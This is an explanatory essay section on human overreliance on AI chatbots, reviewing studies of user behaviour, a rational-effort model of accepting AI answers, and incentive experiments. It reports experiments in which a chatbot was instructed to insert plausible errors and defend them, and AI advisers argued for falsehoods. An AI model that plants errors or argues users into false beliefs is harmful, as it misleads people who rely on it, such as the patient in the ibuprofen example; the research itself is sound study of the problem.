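Researchers can test whether people who overrely put less thought into an answer by watching what they do before they accept it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolls and keystrokes of 77 people as they worked with a GPT-4 chatbot. The participants ranked 15 items by usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They had 15 minutes for each task.

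The researchers had instructed the chatbot to include plausible errors and defend them. For example, it wrote in its summary of the article that sneezing flushed out cells instead of particles. For the summary and trip tasks, they measured overreliance by how many of the planted errors ended up in a participant's final text. For the ranking task, they measured it by how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it. They then used software to group similar stretches of activity, each 10 to 60 seconds long, and looked for groups with unusually high or low overreliance.

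| Task | High overreliance | Low overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | Pasted five or six passages a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | Pasted one to three passages a minute and sometimes edited them |
| Article and trip | – | Read the task page before doing anything else |
| Ranking | Went back to the chatbot for each item | Read the chatbot's answer, then ranked the items alone |
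| Article | Scrolled quickly and pasted long blocks | Made small edits at precise places |
| Ranking | Paused, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | – |

Some of these results are close to circular. The chatbot's text contained the errors, so anyone who pasted all of it would end up with more of them than someone who wrote their own summary, even if neither noticed any errors. Heavy copying explains how the errors got into the final text but is weak evidence about what the person was thinking.

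Reading the task first is more informative because it happens before participants paste anything. Reading first never appeared as a pattern in the groups with high overreliance. Several careful participants said they had an outline or some ideas in mind before they turned to the chatbot. Someone who already knows roughly what the answer should contain can check the chatbot's version against that.

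Laziness does not seem to fully explain overreliance. The nine participants in the last row of the table hesitated, doubted the chatbot and asked it follow-up questions, such as why salt tablets were useful, yet ended up with high overreliance. One said they had argued with the chatbot and "it convinced me". These participants made an effort, but they directed it at questioning the chatbot that had made the error. Similarly, the most trusting participants in *The Decision to Verify* tended to message the same chatbot.

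Liu and colleagues told participants to use the chatbot and set the time limits so that they would need it. They acknowledge that rapid copying may therefore have been a sensible way to finish on time. They also say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance from behaviour. They didn't measure need for cognition, so the study can't show whether the participants who read the task first were people who enjoy thinking.

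### How effort could link personality to behaviour

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, use a simple model to show how effort can lead a rational person to accept an answer that is worse than her own. She can either accept the AI's answer or solve the problem herself. Let P(AI) and P(H) be the chances that the AI and the human are right, γ the reward for a right answer, β the penalty for a wrong one, and λ the cost of the effort of solving it. Accepting is at least as good as solving when

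P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ ÷ (γ + β).

Suppose Grace and Hugo would each be right 90% of the time if they worked a problem out, and the AI is right 80% of the time. They gain 10 units for a right answer and lose 10 for a wrong one. Working the problem out raises the chance of a right answer by 10 percentage points, which is worth 2 units on average (0.10 × 20). Grace likes puzzles, so for her the effort is as bad as losing 1 unit, and she works the problem out. Hugo finds puzzles tedious, so for him the effort is as bad as losing 3 units, and he accepts the AI's answer. He will be wrong twice as often as Grace, and he overrelies whenever the AI is wrong and he would have found the right answer. But his choice is reasonable given how much he dislikes the work. If the stakes were ten times higher, he would work the problem out too.

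In this model, a high need for cognition lowers λ. Fluid intelligence raises P(H) and probably also lowers λ. Trust raises a person's estimate of P(AI), and this can outweigh everything else. If Grace believed that the AI was right 95% of the time, she would accept its answer even if she didn't mind the effort at all. This could be why trust predicted behaviour more consistently than need for cognition did in the puzzle experiments, though the timing of the trust questions could also explain it.

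Holstein and colleagues tested the part of the model about rewards. They had 180 people identify 30 distorted photographs with an AI's advice. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus a 3-pence bonus if they had chosen to solve that image themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus a 6-pence bonus if they had solved the image themselves and the AI had low confidence. The targeted bonus reduced overreliance and improved accuracy, whereas the bonus on every image encouraged people to put earning it ahead of accuracy. People evidently respond to what their effort earns. But the AI was an image classifier rather than a chatbot, and the experiment doesn't show that people with a high need for cognition find effort less taxing.

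The model leaves out checking, which often takes less effort than solving. Adding up the prices, for example, is enough to show that a 10-cent ball doesn't fit the puzzle. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) includes checking as a third option that requires its own effort, and assumes that people learn how reliable an AI is only when they check. A small difference in effort could then grow over time. If Hugo checks less than Grace, he will see fewer of the AI's errors, come to trust it more and have even less reason to check.

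If this happened often, people who dislike thinking should trust AI noticeably more than people who enjoy it. But in Shaw and Nave's Study 1, correlations among the personality and ability measures were all weak, between −0.19 and 0.18. So any such spiral is probably mild, or depends less on need for cognition than on something else, such as how much time people have.

Effort also helps only if people have some relevant knowledge to draw on. Jones and colleagues combined their four experiments and found that when participants had been only 50% sure of their first answer, AI advisers were about 1 percentage point more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. Among participants who had been 90% sure, the difference was about 17 points, mainly because those who were confident and right were harder to talk out of their answer.

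The man with the bad back is in that position. Unlike the bat-and-ball puzzle, the chatbot's two paragraphs about ibuprofen don't contain the information he would need to catch the wrong answer. He could love hard thinking, reread them carefully and still find no flaw, because he lacks a fact about warfarin. Making the effort to call a pharmacist would protect him, but none of these experiments tested whether people who enjoy puzzles are any more willing to do that.
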